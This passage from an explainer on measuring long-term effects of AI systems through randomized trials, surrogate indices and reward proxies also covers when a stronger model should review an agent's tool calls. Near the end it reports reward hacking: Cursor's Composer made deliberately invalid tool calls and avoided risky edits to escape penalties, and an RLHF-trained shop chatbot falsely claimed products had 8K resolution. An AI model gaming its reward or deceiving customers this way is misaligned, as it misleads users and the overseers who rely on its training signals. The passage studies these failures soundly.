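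When applicants could choose their interviewer, 78% picked the AI, and they scored lower on the company's language and analytical tests than those who picked a human. If the company had compared results after offering this choice, the AI would have been judged on weaker applicants. To avoid a similar bias, the researchers kept all applicants in their randomly assigned groups, even though the applicant refused to go on talking to a machine in about 5% of the AI interviews and the system failed in 7%. Excluding these applicants would have meant comparing only those who got on well with the AI against everyone who had a human interviewer.

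It is less clear what caused the improvement. When a recruiter interviewed an applicant, the same recruiter judged the interview. In the AI group, recruiters judged interviews they had not conducted, and they scored these higher than the ones they had conducted themselves. Having a second recruiter judge the human interviews might have had some of the same effect, but the trial didn't include a group to test this.

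In a later version, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the people hired through the AI were no less productive. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) calls this result narrower than the main findings and says the retention measure covers a short period. A month is a long time to wait for a training signal, but it is early to judge retention in an industry where as many as 60% of workers leave each year.

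### Holdout groups and post-periods

A company rarely wants to delay a launch for two years to see how its users fare. It can instead launch to nearly everyone and keep a small random group, called a holdout group, on the old version. *Measuring long-term vs short-term impacts*, a Uxcel lesson for product designers, recommends holdout groups for effects that take months to show.

The holdout can be small because the other group is large. If the developer gave the adviser to 95% of firms, she could detect the 5-point effect with about 615 firms in the holdout, compared with 1,100 in each half of an evenly split trial. But she would need about 12,300 firms altogether. She would also have to maintain whatever the held-out firms use for the full two years. If the company released ten improvements in that time and the holdout received none, the comparison would measure only their combined effect.

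Suppose Google shows some search users more ads for three months. They'll click more because there are more ads, but they may also gradually learn to ignore them. The effect of this learning is much smaller than the effect of having more ads, which keeps shifting with the season and with changes to the system. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), of Google's search advertising team, found it "basically impossible" to separate the two effects with statistical models.

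They solved it by adding a post-period after the three months, when both groups see the same ads again. Since the ads no longer differ, any remaining difference in clicking must come from what the users learned. This method gives no result until the treatment has ended, so they added another comparison. Each day, a new random set of users who normally see the usual ads gets the extra ads for that day only. Comparing them with the users who have had the extra ads all along shows the learning as it happens. Because of these studies, Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years.

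A developer could use a post-period to find out whether the adviser makes owners better at running their firms or only helps while they are using it. After a year, she would give both groups the same access and see whether the firms that had the adviser earlier still did better. But this comparison would include only firms that are still trading. The group that had the adviser earlier would include weak firms that it kept open, while similar firms in the other group would have closed, so the comparison would understate how much owners learned from the adviser.

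### When the control group uses another AI

Many owners of unadvised firms could ask a different chatbot about costs. If 40% of them do, and its advice is equally good, survival in the unadvised group rises from 75% to 77%. The measured effect then shrinks from 5 points to 3, and detecting it takes about 2,900 firms per group.

Otis and colleagues dealt with this in Kenya by telling the control group nothing about generative AI or the assistant. They gave this group business guides instead, partly so that both groups would feel they had been helped and nobody would report better profits just to please the researchers. They recruited in 2023, only months after ChatGPT appeared. Hiding the existence of AI advice from business owners would be much harder now.

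The usual statistical remedy is to divide the measured effect by the difference in use between the groups. All the advised firms used AI advice and 40% of the others did, so the developer divides 3 points by 0.6 and gets 5. This works only if assignment affected survival through AI advice alone and the other chatbot was as good. She also has to know the 40%, which means asking owners whether they used AI advice. The division enlarges the error along with the effect, so it doesn't restore the lost precision.

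For some decisions, 3 points is the right figure. If the developer withdrew her adviser, 40% of its users might turn to the other chatbot, so firms would lose 3 points on average.

### People who drop out

Randomization makes the groups alike at the start, but the people whose outcomes the developer can still find at the end may differ between groups. Suppose she surveys the firms after two years and 5% of each group never reply. Among those that reply, 80% of the advised firms and 75% of the others have survived. If all the missing advised firms closed and all the missing unadvised ones survived, the true survival rates are 76% and 76.25%, and the advice made almost no difference. If the reverse happened, the advice raised survival by almost 10 points. Starting with more firms would not rule out either possibility if 5% of each group were still missing.

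MASAI largely avoided the problem because women couldn't tell which method had been used on their mammograms, so they had no reason to leave one group more than the other. In the Kenyan trial, entrepreneurs had to complete three surveys before they were randomized, and 622 of the 640 who were randomized answered every follow-up in the first two months. This screening keeps the groups comparable, but it limits the results to owners patient enough to answer three surveys, who may also be more patient with advice. For firm survival, a public company register would be better than a survey, at least in countries where small firms register.

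Google identifies users by cookies, small files that browsers store and people can delete, so a long study can follow only the cookies that last. Critics asked whether the learning that Hohnhold and colleagues measured was an artefact of losing the other cookies. The researchers answered that stronger treatments produced larger effects and that ad quality predicted how users' behaviour changed, which would be odd if missing cookies were the cause.

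### Effects on people in the control group

Suppose that every firm the adviser saves survives by taking customers from a neighbour, which then closes. The developer randomly gives the adviser to half the firms in a town, and 77.5% of those firms survive, compared with 72.5% of the rest. The developer measures a 5-point benefit, but the town's overall survival rate is 75%, the same as before, and would still be 75% if every firm got the adviser. Spillovers can also help the control group. If an owner passes the advice on to a friend in that group, the adviser looks less useful than it is.

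The standard solution is to randomize whole towns, so that competing firms are all in the same group. In the first example, the developer would then correctly find no effect. But she would need a larger sample, because firms in one town share a local economy and tend to do well or badly together. If m is the number of firms per town and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes, she needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many firms. With 50 firms per town and a ρ of only 0.05, that is 3.45 times as many, or 76 towns in each group. Randomizing by town also doesn't prevent all spillovers, since a firm that sells online can still affect firms in other towns.

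*The Effects of Search Advertising on Competitors* measures a spillover directly. One company kept buying Google search ads in some regions but not in others, and the study measured the effect on a competitor whose own campaign stayed the same. This method requires knowing in advance which competitor will be affected and persuading it to share its data.

In the interview trial, an offer to one applicant didn't take a place from another, because recruiters judged each applicant against a fixed standard and their clients wanted a steady supply of staff. But applicants in this market often apply to several recruitment companies at once. Some of the extra people who started work might otherwise have taken a similar job through a competitor, so the benefit to PSG is probably larger than the benefit to employment in the Philippines. Randomizing applicants can't measure that difference. Hohnhold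 and colleagues make the same point about their own experiments, which could show how users react to ads but not how advertisers do.

### Updates during the trial

A company that sells AI software will want to improve it before a two-year outcome is known. MASAI's result is for Transpara 1.7.0, but version 2.1 had been available to clinics since December 2024, more than a year before the result came out.

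*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares an old and a new version of a model on 117,709 past mammograms from Norway. The new version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, against 87.1% for the old one. But among 200 interval cancers, where a higher score might have led to an earlier diagnosis, the new version gave the highest score to 89 and the old one to 90. The new version had raised 23 of these cancers to the highest score and lowered 24 from it. It also gave the highest score to more of the women whom radiologists had recalled for what turned out to be a false alarm, 31.4% against 25.2%.

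Rerunning old cases in this way is quick and can show a hospital that an update behaves differently. It can't show how radiologists would have acted on the new scores, so it can't replace another trial.

A developer can avoid the problem by freezing the version, but the result then applies to a version she no longer sells. If she allows updates, she measures the average effect of a changing service, which may be enough if she only wants to know whether offering the service helps. She could also randomize a new set of firms for each release, but each set would have to be large enough on its own, and results for the latest release would always be two years away.

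### Withholding a system

In an evenly split trial of the invented adviser, 1,100 firms go without it for two years, and about 55 of them close that would have survived with it. The developer knows this number only because of the trial, which weakens what seems a strong objection to withholding the adviser. Before the trial, nobody could say whether the adviser helps, and the firms at risk might have been those that received it. In Kenya, the assistant harmed the weaker entrepreneurs, so they were safer in the control group. Otis and colleagues discuss the ethics of this result in an appendix. An ordinary launch would have done the same harm to more people without anyone measuring it.

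Wilder and Zhou (2025), in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact*, argue that researchers who experiment on people are obliged to design the study well enough that the participants' contribution is useful. They object to treating deployment as the final goal, which rewards teams for launching a system without checking whether it helped.

Researchers reduce the disadvantage to the control group by giving it something of value. In MASAI, the control group received the standard of care, a reading by two radiologists. Another common method is a waiting list, where the control group gets the system later. If the outcome takes two years to appear, the control group must wait at least that long, because the comparison ends when everyone has access. If the system can't serve everyone at first, researchers can assign the early places by lottery without withholding any that are available.

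Trials also usually have a rule for stopping early if one group is clearly doing worse, but when the outcome comes late, there is little data to apply it to. MASAI stopped recruiting in December 2022, before most of its interval cancers could have appeared. The researchers checked safety partway through, using results from the first 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts that radiologists with AI support were finding at least as many cancers at screening as those without it (6.1 per 1,000 against 5.1), but the check couldn't show how many they had missed.

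Withholding a system gets harder once people believe in it. Some companies keep testing after a good result. Jabarian says in Chicago Booth Review's *Are AI Interviews Better?* that PSG now randomizes when it deploys its own AI. In Sweden, many regions have already started using AI-supported screening, but a trial large enough to confirm the 12% reduction would need almost 1.2 million women, half of them screened without AI.

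## Randomizing individual decisions

Giving the adviser to half the firms tests the combined effect of all its messages. To measure the effect of one kind of message, the developer has to randomize whether the adviser sends it each time the occasion arises.

Researchers in digital health already run trials like this, called micro-randomized trials. Klasnja, Hekler and colleagues (2015) proposed them in *Micro-Randomized Trials* for phone apps that prompt people to exercise or resist a cigarette. These trials randomize what the app does for each participant at every decision point, meaning every moment when it could send a prompt.

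One example is HeartSteps, a wristband and app that encourage inactive adults to walk. Five times a day, the app decides at random whether to suggest some activity, such as a walk to the water cooler. That makes 210 random decisions per person over six weeks, and the researchers can count the person's steps in the hour after each one.

Each person supplies both hours that followed a suggestion and hours that didn't, so the trial needs few people. Klasnja and colleagues calculated that 43 participants were enough to detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, even if people were available for a suggestion only half the time. The $500 order in the earlier example was the same size relative to the noise, and detecting it took about 1,570 firms per group. The 43 participants would supply about 4,500 usable tosses, so the design needs fewer people but not fewer observations.

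The saving depends on observing a new outcome after each randomized decision. For example, a firm may receive 100 messages, but it survives or closes only once. *MCMTC*, a guide to choosing trial designs for digital health programmes, therefore recommends micro-randomized trials for short-term effects, such as whether a prompt prevents smoking in the next three hours. For outcomes six months away, it recommends randomizing less often, between treatments that last weeks or months.

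### Many tosses and one late outcome

Qian (2025), in *Distal Causal Excursion Effects*, worked out how to link frequent tosses to a single late outcome. Imagine that a participant goes through the whole trial with the usual tosses, except that at decision point t the app always sends a suggestion. Then imagine the same trial with no suggestion at t. The distal causal excursion effect is the average difference in the final outcome between these two versions. If the participant is driving or already walking at t, the app sends nothing in either version. With known probabilities, the effect is

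τ(t) = average of Iₜ × [Aₜ/pₜ − (1 − Aₜ)/(1 − pₜ)] × Y,

where Y is the final outcome, pₜ is the probability of a suggestion, Aₜ is 1 if the app sent one and 0 if it did not, and Iₜ is 1 if the person could receive one and 0 otherwise. This is inverse-probability weighting again. The other 209 decisions don't appear in the formula, because chance settles them in the same way whatever happens at t. Estimating the effect of every possible sequence of 210 decisions would be hopeless.

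Qian applied the method to the 37 people in the first HeartSteps trial, using average daily steps in the sixth week as the late outcome. A suggestion in the first five weeks raised that average by an estimated 69 steps a day, with a 95% interval from −107 to +245. For a suggestion at the first decision point, the estimate was 344 steps (−74 to +761), and the estimate fell by about 3.4 steps with each later point.

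Qian takes this as a sign that early prompts matter most for forming a habit, but the evidence is weak because all three intervals include zero. The 344 steps are also hard to believe. If the effects added up, thirty such suggestions would add more than 10,000 steps a day, the app's entire goal. *Practical Considerations for Data Collection and Management in Mobile Health Micro-randomized Trials* (2018) reports 7,770 possible decision points for the trial, which produced only 37 final outcomes.

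The developer of the invented adviser would face the same shortage. Suppose ten messages each add half a percentage point to a firm's chance of survival, and a separate coin toss decides whether a firm gets each one. She would need about 22,000 firms to detect the average effect of a message. That is roughly a tenth of the number she would need to detect the effect of one particular message, because every firm supplies ten tosses. But it is ten times the 2,200 firms that were enough to detect the effect of all ten messages together. Separate tosses give most firms between three and seven messages, so the firms differ much less than when each gets all ten or none.

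### Reviewing an agent's tool calls

Most experiments on AI agents randomize only once per task. Arena, a company that ranks AI models by how people use them, randomly assigns a main model to each session on its agent platform. In one week, the platform had about 128,000 sessions, averaging 16.5 tool calls each. Comparing these sessions shows which model users are happier with, but not how much any single tool call contributed.

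Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, adapted the micro-randomized trial to agents. Their question is when a stronger model should check an agent's work. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the decision points in advance. Here, a decision point occurs whenever the agent proposes a tool call, which the system holds back before it runs.
2. Record the history, written Hₜ: the task, everything the agent has seen and done so far, the earlier tosses and the proposed call.
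3. Toss a fair coin. Either a reviewer checks the call or the call runs at once.
4. Let the agent continue, tossing again at each new proposal, and record at the end whether it completed the task.

The effect of a review at one point is called the blip effect:

b(h; π) = average of [Yₜ(1; π) − Yₜ(0; π)], given that Hₜ = h.

Yₜ(1; π) is the final result if the reviewer checks this call, and Yₜ(0; π) the final result if nobody does, where π is the rule for reviewing all later calls. The same history hardly ever occurs twice, so Sawarni and colleagues average the blip effect over groups of similar decisions, such as all proposals to cancel an order.

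To estimate the effect of a review, they train a model to predict the final result from the history, with and without a review. The difference between the two predictions is a provisional estimate. For a reviewed call, they correct it by adding twice the prediction error (the actual result minus the predicted one). For an unreviewed call, they subtract twice the error. The error is doubled because each option had a probability of one half. The corrected estimates are right on average even if the predictions are poor, and better predictions only reduce the noise.

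The formula includes the rule π because the effect of a decision depends on later decisions. In the invented example, the cost-cutting advice would have added 9 points to survival, but it added only 5 because some owners laid off their only salesperson. Suppose the adviser can later send a warning that prevents those lay-offs. The advice then adds 5 points if the warning is never sent, 9 if it is always sent and 7 if a fair coin decides. An experimenter who tosses a coin for both messages measures an effect of 7 points, but she should expect 5 if she then drops the warning. Qian describes a similar problem with annoying prompts. If each prompt weakens the next, trials that send prompts at different rates will measure different effects.

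Sawarni and colleagues therefore also estimate the blip effect when no later call gets a review. This is harder because a run with eight later proposals has only a 1 in 256 chance of getting no further review. They must therefore model the effects of the later reviews and subtract them, and the estimate is reliable only if that model has the right form. The same approach lets them estimate the gain from a whole review policy, such as "review every request for order details and nothing else".

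The test used τ-bench Retail, where an agent handles orders for simulated customers. The agents were two small models, GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku 5.5. The reviewer, GPT-6 Luna, could approve a call, replace it or suggest a question for the customer. Each agent completed 2,280 randomized runs, ten on each of 228 tasks. Reviewing GPT-5 nano's lookups and reviewing its order changes both made it more successful. Reviewing Claude Haiku 5.5's lookups had almost no effect on average, but reviewing its lookups of account details helped.

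The researchers also used the 2,280 randomized GPT-5 nano runs to estimate the gain from each of nine review policies compared with never reviewing. To check these estimates, they ran the agent 456 times under each policy and measured the gain directly. Both methods found a gain for all nine policies, and for eight the direct estimate fell inside the 95% interval from the randomized runs. This is good evidence that one set of randomized runs can replace many separate tests, at least for this agent. The check would not reveal a small bias, though, because a success rate measured over 456 runs can easily be 2 percentage points off by chance.

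In ToolSandbox, a simulated phone, the agents could use 33 tools for things like messages and reminders, and the score gave partial credit. For GPT-5 nano, reviewing all calls about time and calculations raised the score by 1.8 points (interval −0.2 to 3.8). Within that group, reviewing only the tool that turns a date and time into a timestamp raised it by 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6). A developer who can afford to review only some calls could start with that tool after a separate trial, which the researchers recommend for any tool chosen this way. They looked at 49 groups of calls, and even if reviews did nothing, two or three groups would probably have intervals that exclude zero.

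These outcomes arrived at the end of a short simulated task, which on τ-bench Retail lasted at most 100 steps. The experiments also attribute outcomes to the review step rather than to the agent's own action. Sawarni and colleagues suggest scoring decisions by their blip effects to find which matter most, but a low score could mean either that the agent's calls were fine or that the reviewer missed what was wrong with them.

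Unlike counterfactual replay, this method doesn't require restoring a saved state, so it could work outside a simulation. Whenever the adviser is about to recommend cutting costs, the developer can toss a coin to decide whether a second model checks the message first. She would need software that reliably recognizes such recommendations, which are harder to detect than tool calls.

### Randomness that is already there

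A language model already makes random choices when it samples each token, so if the same owner asks the same question twice, it might advise cutting costs the first time and raising prices the second. Athey and colleagues call each such exchange a micro experiment, an experiment on a single user. If the developer records the probability of the advice the model gave, she can use it as the propensity.

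Logged probabilities could correct the estimate from the records in which the advice seemed to lower survival by 13 points. Suppose the developer had logged each firm's probability of getting the advice, 80% or 20%, before she deleted the accounts. Inverse-probability weighting counts the 260 advised survivors with a logged probability of 80% as 325 (260/0.8) and the 95 with a probability of 20% as 475 (95/0.2), which makes 800 survivors out of a weighted 1,000 advised firms. The same calculation for the unadvised firms gives 750 out of 1,000. The difference is the true effect of 5 points, and she can calculate it without knowing which firms were struggling.

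A log of token probabilities gives the probability of one exact wording, but the analyst needs the probability of recommending cuts in any wording. If each token in a 200-token message has a probability of 70%, the whole message has a probability of about 1 in 10³¹. Weighting a firm by the inverse of that probability would give it a weight of about 10³¹, which is useless.

Athey and colleagues describe ways around this. The developer can have the model answer the same request several more times and count how often it recommends cuts. With 20 extra answers, an estimate of 80% would typically be off by about 9 percentage points. She can also have the model write two messages and toss a coin to decide which one to send. Each message then has a 50% chance of being sent, however unlikely its exact wording. Among firms where only one of the two messages recommended cuts, she can compare the firms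 that received that message with the firms that received the other one. This doubles the cost of generating messages. She should generate both when the request is made, because the model may be unavailable when the outcome arrives two years later.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning may determine the answer. Once it ends with "recommend cuts", the probability of a cost-cutting message is close to 1, even if another attempt would have reached a different conclusion. The extra answers therefore have to start from the owner's question, with new reasoning each time.

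Even then, the comparison measures the effect of the recommendation together with everything that tends to accompany it. If the adviser's cost-cutting messages are also blunter, the estimate includes the effect of the bluntness. Athey and colleagues argue that this combined effect is what matters to someone who wants the model to write more of these messages, since the new ones would probably be blunt too.

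### Actions a model always or never takes

Weighting works only if every option had a real chance of being chosen in every situation being studied, a condition statisticians call positivity. Suppose the adviser always recommended cuts to the 80% of struggling firms with high rents and never to the rest, instead of giving every struggling firm an 80% chance of the advice. The developer would see the same 400 advised firms and 100 unadvised ones, but each firm's probability of being advised would be 1 or 0. She could not separate the effect of the advice from that of the rent.

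Probabilities close to 1 or 0 are almost as bad, because the number of firms she needs is proportional to 1/[p(1 − p)], where p is the probability that the model gives the advice. If p is 2%, she needs about 13 times as many firms as she would at 50%, and if p is 0.1%, about 250 times as many. Many applications also set the model to always pick the most probable token, which removes nearly all the randomness.

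Training can also remove this randomness. If reinforcement learning makes an adviser very consistent, its logs contain little to learn from. If the adviser never gives a useful piece of advice, the developer can't estimate that advice's value from the logs, however many she has. She can fix this by setting a minimum probability, for example by sending each of two messages at least 10% of the time. At 10%, she needs only 2.8 times as many firms as with a 50/50 split.

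### Which decisions to leave to chance

Klasnja and colleagues suggest randomizing prompts whose effects researchers don't yet know. HeartSteps never sends a suggestion to someone who is driving, because that would be dangerous. The researchers also planned to send suggestions only 40% of the time to avoid annoying people, although Qian gives the probability in the trial as 60%.

The same principle allows an AI system to choose at random when a competent professional could reasonably pick either option. A triage system could randomly order two patients who seem equally urgent, but it should never randomize whether someone with chest pain is seen before someone with a sprained ankle. For high-stakes actions, the developer can sometimes randomize which ones get an extra check on top of the usual safeguards, as Sawarni and colleagues did with reviews. But a developer who already knows that the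 check prevents serious harm shouldn't withhold it.

Randomizing between two nearly equal messages does little harm to each firm. If one message is better for survival by half a percentage point, choosing by a fair coin lowers a firm's chance of survival by a quarter of a point compared with always sending the better one. But learning which is better takes a trial with 234,000 firms. Half of them get the worse message, and about 585 close as a result, compared with 55 in the trial of the 5-point effect. Without the trial, the developer would have to guess, and a wrong guess would give every firm the worse message.

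Leaving dangerous decisions out of the randomization also limits what a researcher can learn. If she suspects that a message ruins a fifth of the firms that follow it, a small trial could confirm her suspicion, but she can't ethically run one.

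## Standing in for late outcomes with early measurements

Even if the developer randomizes the adviser's messages, she has to wait two years for the outcomes. But if owners share their accounts, she can see each firm's bank balance after three months. An early measurement that stands in for a late outcome is a proxy, which statisticians also call a surrogate. Cancer researchers use tumour size as a proxy for how long patients live when measuring survival would take too long.

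### The surrogate index

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, showed how to combine several early measurements into one estimate of an effect on a late outcome. Their method needs two data sets. One is an experiment that has produced the early measurements but not yet the outcome. The other is a set of records, from other people or firms, that contains both. The method has three steps:

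1. In the records, fit a model that predicts the late outcome from the early measurements, along with anything known about each case beforehand.
2. Use that model to predict the late outcome of everyone in the experiment.
3. Compare the average prediction in the treated group with the average in the untreated group.

The prediction is the surrogate index. Written out, it is

μ(s, x) = average of Y in the records, among cases with S = s and X = x,

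where Y is the late outcome, S the early measurements and X the facts from before the treatment.

Suppose that in the adviser's old records, 60% of firms that were short of cash after three months survived two years, compared with 90% of the rest. The developer sends the cost-cutting advice to a random half of a new set of firms. Three months later, 40% of the advised firms and 50% of the others are short of cash. Predicted survival is 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 90% = 78% for the advised firms and 75% for the others, so the effect estimated with the index is 3 percentage points.

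The true effect is 5 points. The index misses two of them because cutting costs also helps in ways that don't affect the bank balance within three months, such as a cheaper lease that starts later in the year.

Using the index also takes fewer firms. Predicted survival is always either 60% or 90%, so it varies much less from firm to firm than survival itself. If there are enough old records to make the predictions precise, detecting a 3-point difference in them takes about 385 firms per group, compared with 1,100 to detect the 5-point effect on survival.

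### What the method assumes

The estimate is right only if three conditions hold. The first is unconfoundedness, which randomizing the advice ensures. The second is surrogacy, which the statistician Ross Prentice proposed in 1989. It requires that once we know a firm's early measurements, learning whether it got the advice tells us nothing more about its chance of survival. This fails if the advice affects survival by any route that the measurements miss, such as the cheaper lease.

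The remaining assumption, comparability, is that firms with the same early measurements have the same chance of survival in the records as in the experiment. Records from boom years would violate this assumption if the experiment ran in a recession.

Surrogacy can fail even when the whole effect passes through the early measurement. Suppose a cash shortage lowers survival by only 10 points, and the rest of the 30-point gap in the records arises because badly run firms tend both to run short of cash and to close. Preventing shortages in 10% of firms would then raise survival by 1 point, but the index would still give an estimate of 3. According to *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024), ignoring this kind of confounding makes estimates of the long-term effect too high. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) develops a version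 of the method for such confounding.

Using more early measurements makes surrogacy more plausible, because they cover more of the ways an action can affect the late outcome. But the two data sets cannot confirm surrogacy, since neither contains both the treatment and the late outcome.

### How well it has worked

Athey and colleagues tested the index on Greater Avenues to Independence, a job-assistance programme for welfare recipients in California. Researchers ran a randomized trial of the programme in the late 1980s, and the participants' employment records cover nine years. In Riverside, the programme raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over all 36 quarters, with a standard error of 1.2.

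Athey and colleagues then tried to recover this number without Riverside's late outcomes. They used records of 13,725 people from three other locations, ignoring who had been in the programme. With one quarter of employment, earnings and welfare payments as the early measurements, the index gave an effect of 1.1 points. With six quarters it gave 6.1 points, with a standard error of 0.6. The programme's effect on employment during those six quarters was 11.7 points, so assuming that this early effect would last would have given almost twice the nine-year figure.

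The paper reports a 35% reduction in standard errors, although a fall from 1.2 to 0.6 would be a 50% reduction. The index is more precise than the real outcome because it leaves out later events in people's lives that their early records could not predict. This is a benefit only if the programme did not affect those events.

Because the trial had recorded everything, the researchers could check the assumptions. Surrogacy held up fairly well: among people with the same first six quarters, those in the programme later worked only 0.4 points more than those outside it, which chance could easily explain. Comparability held up less well, since people in Riverside later worked about 1.1 points less than people elsewhere with the same early records, a gap about three times its standard error. The estimate was still close to the measured effect. Without assuming surrogacy, the same six quarters would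 have been compatible with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points, so the estimate's precision came mostly from that assumption.

Nobody could have known beforehand that six quarters of data would be enough, since four quarters gave an estimate of 4.7 points. Athey and colleagues therefore propose a public library of indices that have matched long-run results. The developer of an AI business adviser would have to start her own library, with at least one trial that runs the full two years.

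Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, tested the surrogate index on nine randomized trials in development economics. The trials studied programs including cash grants in Uganda, psychotherapy in Pakistan and deworming in Kenya, and measured outcomes 5 to 20 years later. The index underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average, and every prediction method they tried erred in the same direction. Its standard errors were 52% as large as those from the real late outcomes.

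The hypothetical adviser's 5-point effect on survival is about 0.12 standard deviations, so an error of that size would make the index understate the effect by roughly two points.

Bernard and colleagues blame missing measurements and errors in the prediction models. They found no sign that the index did better where the model predicted the late outcome more accurately, so accurate prediction does not guarantee an accurate estimate of the effect. They suggest treating the index as a reasonable lower bound on the true effect. That is fair if the routes to the late outcome that the early measurements miss are mostly beneficial, but the method does not ensure this.

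### Skipping maintenance

Suppose the adviser tells some owners to skip maintenance for a year. They save money at once, so only 30% of them are short of cash after three months. In the second year their ovens and vans start to break down, which lowers survival by 10 points whatever a firm's cash position. If the developer tests this advice alongside the cost-cutting advice, she gets:

| | Short of cash at three months | Predicted survival | Actual survival |
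|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| Cut costs | 40% | 78% | 80% |
| Skip maintenance | 30% | 81% | 71% |

Skipping maintenance raises the index by 6 points, twice as much as cutting costs does, but it lowers firms' survival by 4 points. The developer could detect the false benefit with 90 firms per group. Detecting the harm would take about 1,930 firms per group and two years.

She would not notice the problem by looking at individual firms, because in every row of the table a firm with enough cash is 30 percentage points more likely to survive than one without. Bank balance predicts survival very well, but it ranks the two pieces of advice in the wrong order. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox.

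*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, most of whom did not think such reversals were a common problem. In 200 experiments at Netflix, launch decisions made after two weeks would have matched those made after two months 95% of the time. The participants also thought that the short-run version of an outcome, such as daily use after a week instead of after six months, is often hard to beat as a proxy. The adviser can't use this kind of proxy, because nearly every firm is still trading after three months.

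Effects do sometimes reverse over time when a change affects quality. For a random group of users, Facebook switched off some of the quality signals in its ranking, including those aimed at clickbait. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had risen above that of the comparison group by three months.

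The 95% figure is reassuring about ordinary product changes, but equipment usually takes longer than two months to wear out. Platforms also know less about harmful changes than about helpful ones, because teams usually stop experiments that are obviously going badly.

### What training does to a proxy

Even if reversals are rare among the things people choose to test, training can make them common because it favours whichever actions raise the proxy most. Suppose the untrained adviser tells 98% of firms to cut costs and 2% to skip maintenance. The average benefit across all firms is 3.1 points on the index, while the true average is 4.8. A developer who compared the two would conclude that her proxy slightly understated the benefit but was otherwise safe.

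She now uses predicted survival as the reward. Advice to skip maintenance earns 3 points more than advice to cut costs, so each update makes the maintenance advice slightly more common. If training continues until the adviser gives only that advice, the index nearly doubles to 6 points, while firms survive 4 points less often than they would with no adviser.

The wider the range of advice a model can give, the more likely it is that some of it will raise bank balances without helping firms, such as advice to pay suppliers late or run down stock. If the model occasionally gives such advice during training, the higher reward will make it more common, even if no one intended this.

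Training also makes the old records out of date. In those records, firms with enough cash survive 90% of the time, but once every firm is skipping maintenance the figure is 80%, and nobody can see the change for two years. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people start optimizing for it. One participant in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe pointed out that if users who are active after 7 days tend to be active after 60, a team can raise 7-day activity by sending everyone a notification every seventh day, which does little for 60-day activity.

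More measurements can help here too. Athey and colleagues consider an analyst who learned from informative adverts that clicks predict purchases. She will overrate a clickbait advert if she judges it by clicks alone, but she would do better if she also counted the time people spend on the seller's website. Similarly, a developer could measure the condition of a firm's equipment as well as its bank balance. She would have to think of measuring it, and she would need old records of firms that let their equipment decline.

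### Proxies in production at Cursor

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, trains its models on proxies that it collects from people using them. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit, and the programmer can accept the suggestion by pressing a key. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain the reward with a simplified example: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

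0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model earns most by staying silent whenever p is below 25%. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions than the one before it and users accepted 28% more of those they saw. Multiplying the two (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) shows that people accepted about as many suggestions as before, if they typed as much. The gain came from fewer interruptions.

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, does longer tasks, such as editing several files and running commands. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle in which Cursor collects billions of tokens of real use, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model, runs automatic tests and releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours, so users can get a new version several times a day. In a randomized comparison with Composer 1.5, the edits that stayed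 in users' code rose by 2.28%, messages from dissatisfied users fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. The researchers give no margins of error and don't say how long an edit has to stay in the code to count.

Composer also found ways to earn reward without doing the work. Cursor originally threw out any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make one on purpose when it was likely to fail a task, to avoid the penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Part of the reward also depended on the model's edits, and Composer learned to put off risky ones by asking the user clarifying questions, since code it hadn't written could not count against it. Cursor noticed in its monitoring that the share of responses with edits was falling, and changed the reward.

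Jackson and colleagues think cheating is a bigger risk in live training than in simulation but also harder to get away with, because real users complain when a product fails them. That is a good argument about faults users notice quickly, but Jackson and colleagues say Composer gets most of its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. An edit that works today but makes the software hard to change next year would stay in the code without drawing complaints. At one release every five hours, Cursor could ship about 3,500 versions in two years, before the first two-year result arrived.

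As agents take on longer tasks, Jackson and colleagues expect users to return only every few hours, or less often. Users would then give feedback less often, but on finished work instead of single edits.

### Showing raters a simulated consequence

Companies train chatbots on ratings that people give at the end of a conversation, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A rating of advice is partly a prediction, because the rater hasn't yet seen how the advice turns out, and the chatbot's words influence that prediction. A chatbot can therefore earn high ratings by making people too optimistic about its advice.

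Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, built a simulated shop to study this. The chatbot can see the features of three products and the customer can't. The customer needs one particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, asks the chatbot about it, and buys one product or none. The researchers scored each result by its true utility:

- 0 if the customer buys nothing.
- −1 if the product lacks the required feature.
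- The lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the customer paid, if the product has the feature.

A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated both the customer and the rater. When it rated conversations as soon as they ended, training steadily raised satisfaction while true utility fell below zero. In one example, the trained chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

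The alternative method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), changes only what the rater sees. After the customer decides, the model simulates the consequence, such as the new television turning out not to be 8K, and the rater then gives its rating. The chatbot trained on these ratings improved on both satisfaction and true utility, and in the same example it truthfully said that none of the televisions had 8K.

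Liang and colleagues then tested both chatbots on 200 people, who shopped for invented products with requirements that the researchers had set:

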